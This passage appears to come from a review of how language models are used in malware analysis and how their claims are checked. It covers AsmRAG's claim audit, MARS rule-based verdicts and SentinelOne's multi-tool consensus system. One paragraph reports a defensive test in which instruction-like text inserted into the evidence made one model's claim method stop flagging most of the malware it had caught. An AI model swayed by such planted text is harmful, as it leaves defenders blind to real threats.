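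Self-checking can miss a false claim if the questions don't test it against the sample. For the invented report, the model might generate the question "Is T1547.001 the technique for registry Run keys?" The correct answer is yes whether or not the sample writes a Run key, so the false claim stays in the report. "Which instruction in the sample writes a Run key?" is a better question, provided that the model searches the code to answer it. Even a direct question can fail, as when the model in the TTPDetect study confirmed its own wrong T1070 label.

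Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues describe a version in which the model answers the questions from supplied source data, which is safer than relying on memory. They state in their abstract that LCC-LLM uses Chain-of-Verification to validate indicators, but the published validation algorithm has no step that writes or answers verification questions. Of the 183,070 training examples, 7,875 do use the method. In tests, the long reasoning the model learned from such examples often used up the output limit and cut off the report.

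Repeated checking doesn't remove all the errors, even when the model can examine the sample again. In *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), an analyst at the German security company G DATA tested Claude models on samples the analyst already knew well, adding verification passes for addresses, hashes, file paths, registry keys and similar details. After five passes, the reports still had frequent mistakes in indicators, in the relations between files and in the places where malware installs itself to survive a restart. The analyst gives no error rate, so "frequent" is an experienced user's judgement.

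A simple search of the evidence would also miss one error from the same test. GPT 5.1-mini reported decalage.info as a very suspicious domain in a malicious Office document, and the larger GPT 5.1 later made the same mistake. The domain belongs to the developer of oletools, the software that had examined the document. Oletools prints the domain in a banner at the top of its output, and the models copied it from there, though it had nothing to do with the sample. Removing such banners before the model receives the output would prevent this error.

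### Similar text with the wrong answer

The scores for LCC-LLM's fine-tuned model show how far a report's style can differ from its accuracy. Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues used MiniLM, the small encoder, to turn each response and a reference answer into vectors, and measured how similar the vectors were. The average over 43 types of task was 0.634. For three tasks, they also checked the exact answers:

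| Task | Similarity | Exact score |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning ATT&CK techniques | 0.761 | F1 0.426 (precision 0.526, recall 0.357) |
| Naming the malware family | 0.655 | 0.0% accuracy |
| Finding vulnerable code | 0.506 | CWE F1 0.0 |

On the family task, the model never gave the right name and consistently wrote the word "classification" instead. Its similarity score was still above the average for all tasks, so a figure caption in the paper lists family classification as a relative strength. A family name is one word in a long report, so getting it wrong barely changes the vector. On the technique task, about half of the technique numbers the model gave were right, and it found just over a third of the correct ones.

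The training results have the same weakness. By the end of training, the model predicted the next token correctly 95% of the time, but templates had produced more than half of the dataset's examples, so much of the text was easy to predict. Similarity can reasonably test whether a report has the expected style and topics, but it can't replace exact scoring for names and numbers, just as BERTScore couldn't establish whether the VirusTotal explanations were right.

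In one printed response, the label "AgentTesla (Downloader)" contradicts the claim that the program's code uses no network functions, because a downloader has to fetch files over a network. The two halves of the label also don't match, since Agent Tesla is a password stealer. Both halves look normal in a malware report, so the response could still have a fairly high similarity score.

Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues didn't compare the same model with and without retrieved material, or with and without the validation algorithm, so their scores can't show whether either one reduces unsupported claims. They nevertheless conclude in the abstract that retrieval and verification improve reliability.

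The abstract also reports a case study on real samples from MalwareBazaar with a "10/10 structured analysis pass rate", but the body of the paper doesn't list the ten samples, define a pass or include a table of results. It instead describes five test scenarios and prints the responses, several of which were cut off by the output limit. The phrase "structured analysis" suggests that a report passed if it had all the required parts, whether or not its contents were correct. Until the team publishes these details, the 10/10 result is not usable evidence of accuracy.

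### AsmRAG: checking an explanation against two functions

Most systems in this field retrieve text about malware. Karbab (2026), in *AsmRAG*, retrieved machine code from known programs and used it to explain why a new program looked malicious. The system works on assembly, the processor's instructions written as text:

1. It disassembles the program and turns each function into a vector.
2. It removes functions that closely resemble common library code.
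3. For each remaining function, it retrieves the most similar functions from a collection of malicious and harmless programs.
4. It gives the function a score, which is the share of the total similarity that comes from malicious matches.
5. It flags functions that score above 0.70, and classifies the program as malicious if it has flagged more than 15% of the functions.
6. It picks the family with the most similar code, then the flagged function that best represents that family.
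7. A language model receives this function and its closest match from the family, and explains what they have in common.

Suppose a function has three malicious matches with similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and one harmless match at 0.6. Its score is 2.6 / 3.2 = 0.81, so the system flags it. The system detected malware with an F1 of 96% on test programs newer than those in the collection.

Karbab then audited the explanations for 500 malicious programs. They contained 2,148 separate claims, such as that a function decrypts text in a certain way. Claude Opus 4.5 judged each claim three times, with the assembly of both functions in front of it, and the majority label counted:

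| Type of claim | Claims | Supported | Partially supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, such as constants and loops | 1,084 | 97.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Structural, such as how the function uses Windows functions | 617 | 90.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Behavioural, such as the function's role in an attack | 447 | 81.6% | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| All | 2,148 | 91.1% | 6.3% | 2.6% |

The rates for the three claim types imply about 50 unsupported claims, or 2.3%, slightly below the reported overall rate of 2.6%. About two thirds of these were behavioural, although only a fifth of all claims were. This is understandable, because a constant is visible in the instructions, while the purpose of a network message may depend on code elsewhere.

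Karbab labelled a claim "partially supported" when it was true of the retrieved function but only weakly recoverable from the function under study. The retrieved function comes from another file, so much of the evidence for these claims is external to the sample, which makes the label more lenient than it sounds. An analyst who requires clear evidence from the sample would reject 8.9% of all claims and 18.4% of behavioural claims.

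The judgements seem fairly reliable. A reverse engineer with 11 years of experience independently labelled 200 of the claims and agreed with the model on 181. Only three of the 19 disagreements were between "supported" and "unsupported". Even a 2.6% rate of unsupported claims can affect many reports. Each explanation had about four claims, so if each unsupported claim was in a different explanation, about one explanation in nine contained one.

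A separate check used malware for which Karbab had the source code. A program searched the source for every named algorithm and specific constant in 120 explanations and found no match for 11 of 527 references (2.1%). Most of the 11 gave a specific name to ordinary code, such as calling a custom hash "CRC-32". The check is a useful addition because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. But it only establishes that a name or constant occurs somewhere in the source, not that the explanation describes its use correctly. It also doesn't cover the broader behavioural claims.

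### Why AsmRAG's low rate may not carry over

Each explanation covered one function, and the language model had the complete code for it. All 500 programs were known malware, and Karbab had excluded packed files. Explanations of harmless programs that the system wrongly flagged might contain more unsupported claims. Karbab also didn't test the same language model without the retrieved function, so the audit can't show that retrieval lowered the rate.

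Confirming a model's individual claims about a sample doesn't establish its malware family. In Karbab's main example, the model's output described two functions that find a Windows library in memory and use a hash called ROR-13 to locate the functions inside it. Karbab confirmed each of these points in the sample's assembly. The output also linked the sample to the Ramnit family, but unrelated malware uses the same technique, so the technique alone can't confirm that link.

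Reports about a whole device had a much higher share of unsupported claims. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) examined six reports by three models on two Android investigations. In a public test case, 125 of 547 claims were unsupported (23%), and in a case involving a physical device, 38 of 48 were (79%). The comparison with AsmRAG is rough because the task was different and the second case was small, but it suggests that the 2.6% figure depends heavily on how narrow the question is and how much of the evidence the model receives.

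### MARS: calculating the verdict from claims

Choi (2026), in *MARS*, tested whether fixed rules could make a model's verdicts better. In this system, the model lists claims about a program, and each claim has a category and a severity from 1 to 5. Ordinary software then adds up a score:

score = Σ category weight × severity multiplier

Suspicious use of Windows functions has a weight of 2.2, for instance, and signs that a program is harmless have a weight of −1.5. The multiplier runs from 0.55 for severity 1 to 1.5 for severity 5. Suppose a model makes these claims:

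- Suspicious functions, severity 4: 2.2 × 1.25 = 2.75
- A network address, severity 3: 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.00
- A trusted signature, severity 2: −1.5 × 0.75 = −1.125

The total score is 2.625. Choi set the thresholds separately for each model, using other files. The program is suspicious under Gemma4-31B's thresholds of 2.1 for suspicious and 4.2 for malicious, but benign under GLM-5.2's threshold of 3.025. Because the rules treat false claims the same as true ones, if the model also invents a claim with severity 3 that the program survives a restart, the score rises by 2.0 and the verdict becomes malicious with Gemma4-31B's thresholds and suspicious with GLM-5.2's.

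Choi compared this method with simply asking the model for a verdict, on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. The table covers the programs for which both methods produced a usable result:

| Model | Accuracy of direct verdicts | Accuracy of verdicts from claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 86.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8% | 85.3% |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9% | 85.2% |
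| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 90.6% |

Direct verdicts were more accurate than claims for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. Adjusting the thresholds didn't close the gap, though other categories or weights might. But for another model, Gemma3-27B, which its provider had withdrawn, claims did better by 16.3 points because the direct verdicts flagged many harmless programs.

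High accuracy here doesn't prove that a model correctly identified what the programs do. A simple classifier that used only processor type, file size, randomness of the data, packing and signature status reached a balanced accuracy of 93.6% on the Windows files and 88.8% on the Linux files. It used no code, text strings or function names. The malicious and harmless files in this collection differed so much in these basic features that a model could reach the right verdict from them alone.

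Fixed rules didn't make the verdicts more stable either. Choi ran three models ten times on each of 30 Windows programs. When the models gave verdicts directly, the decision whether to raise an alert was the same in all ten runs for 74 of the 90 model-program pairs. When fixed rules derived the verdicts from the models' claims, the decision was the same for 59 pairs. The rules always give the same result for the same claims, but the models' claims changed from one run to the next.

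Choi then altered the evidence before the models received it. Removing indicator fields lowered the share of malware that triggered an alert by 29.2 percentage points for the claim method and 10.0 for direct verdicts. Text that resembled instructions had little effect on average, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the claim method stopped raising an alert for 28 of the 44 malicious programs it had previously caught. With GLM-5.2, it still caught all 64 that it had caught before. These tests changed the collected evidence but not the programs, so they don't show how easily an attacker could produce the same effect.

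In an optional second pass, the same model labels each claim as supported, a hypothesis or unsupported. These labels didn't affect the score in the tested version. The deployed version gives hypotheses less weight and leaves out unsupported claims, but Choi didn't evaluate that procedure. The study also didn't measure how many claims were correct, so it has no unsupported-claim rate to compare with AsmRAG's.

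MARS lets an analyst see how each claim affected the verdict and change the rules without running the model again. Choi recalculated all 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including those from two models that were no longer available. This is useful for reviewing old decisions, but a verdict can be reproducible even if it is based on a false claim.

### Comparing several reverse-engineering tools

Some errors come from the tools and not from the language model. The security company SentinelOne built a system for macOS malware that compares the output of four programs for taking software apart: radare2, Ghidra, Binary Ninja and IDA Pro. According to SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine*, the system works in three stages:

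1. Four agents run in turn, one for each tool. Each receives the earlier findings, accepts or rejects them using its own tool's output, and adds new ones.
2. The agents review one another's findings in a different order. They have instructions to be sceptical and to give a reason for each rejection.
3. Another agent writes the report and attaches a code address and a piece of decompiled code to each claimed capability.

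In a test on the SysJoker malware, radare2 gave part of a server address as /api/req_res. Ghidra recovered the correct path, /api/req/res, and the system rejected radare2's version. A defender searching network logs for the wrong path would have found nothing. In another case, the system removed a "download" command that existed only in Binary Ninja's output. It also rejected a supposed address on the Tor anonymity network that turned out to be standard text from the Go programming language.

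A simple majority vote could have discarded some correct findings. In one sample, only the Ghidra agent initially found a set of hidden strings, and the other agents confirmed them when asked to check that finding. SentinelOne gives only examples and does not count the errors the system missed or the correct claims it rejected.

Agreement between the agents is also weaker evidence than agreement between four independent analyses. Each agent receives the earlier conclusions, and all of them run on Claude models, so they may share a misunderstanding. In the second stage, the agents read a summary of the findings instead of the full disassembly, which makes it harder to notice anything the summary left out. All four tools examine the file without running it, so packing can hide the same code from all of them.

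The system also needs to check whether its tools ran successfully. In early versions of SentinelOne's system, the scripts that ran the tools printed "Analysis complete" even if a tool had failed. The agent then read an empty file and produced meaningless findings. SentinelOne changed the scripts to stop with an error message when a tool failed.

### What the analyst still has to verify

Each kind of check detects some errors and lets others through:

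| Check | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the form | An incomplete IP address | A real technique number for behaviour that isn't there |
| Searching a catalogue | A CVE number with no record | A real vulnerability that the program doesn't exploit |
| Searching the tool output | An address that the model made up | An address that belongs to the tool |
| Having the model check itself | A slip in a long draft | A mistake that the model repeats |
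| Having another model read the cited function | An operation that the function doesn't perform | A function that the program never runs |
| Comparing static tools | Text that one tool garbled | Code that packing hides from all of them |
| Applying fixed rules to claims | A verdict that doesn't follow from the claims | A false claim |

Behavioural claims deserve the most attention because they were unsupported about fifteen times as often as mechanical ones in Karbab's audit. For each behavioural claim, the analyst should read the cited function's instructions and check that the program can reach the function, either by tracing calls from the program's start or by finding the action in a sandbox log.

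Before an address goes into a blocking tool, someone needs to confirm that it came from the sample and that the program uses it for something malicious. A person also needs to decide the overall verdict. The G DATA analyst considered verdicts the least reliable part of the reports, because the models misjudged the importance of what they found and relied mostly on antivirus results when they had them. Telling the models to ignore those results helped only partly.

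Some claims are much easier to test if the model writes a script. The G DATA analyst had models write programs that decrypt hidden files or extract a server address, because running such a program on the sample quickly shows whether the method works. For one sample, the analyst had spent about six hours developing a script. The models took 30 minutes, but their script worked only on that sample. The analyst still has to read the script, because it could print an invented address. The analyst can also change the encrypted data in a copy of the file and run the script again. If the output stays the same, the script probably isn't reading the address from the sample.
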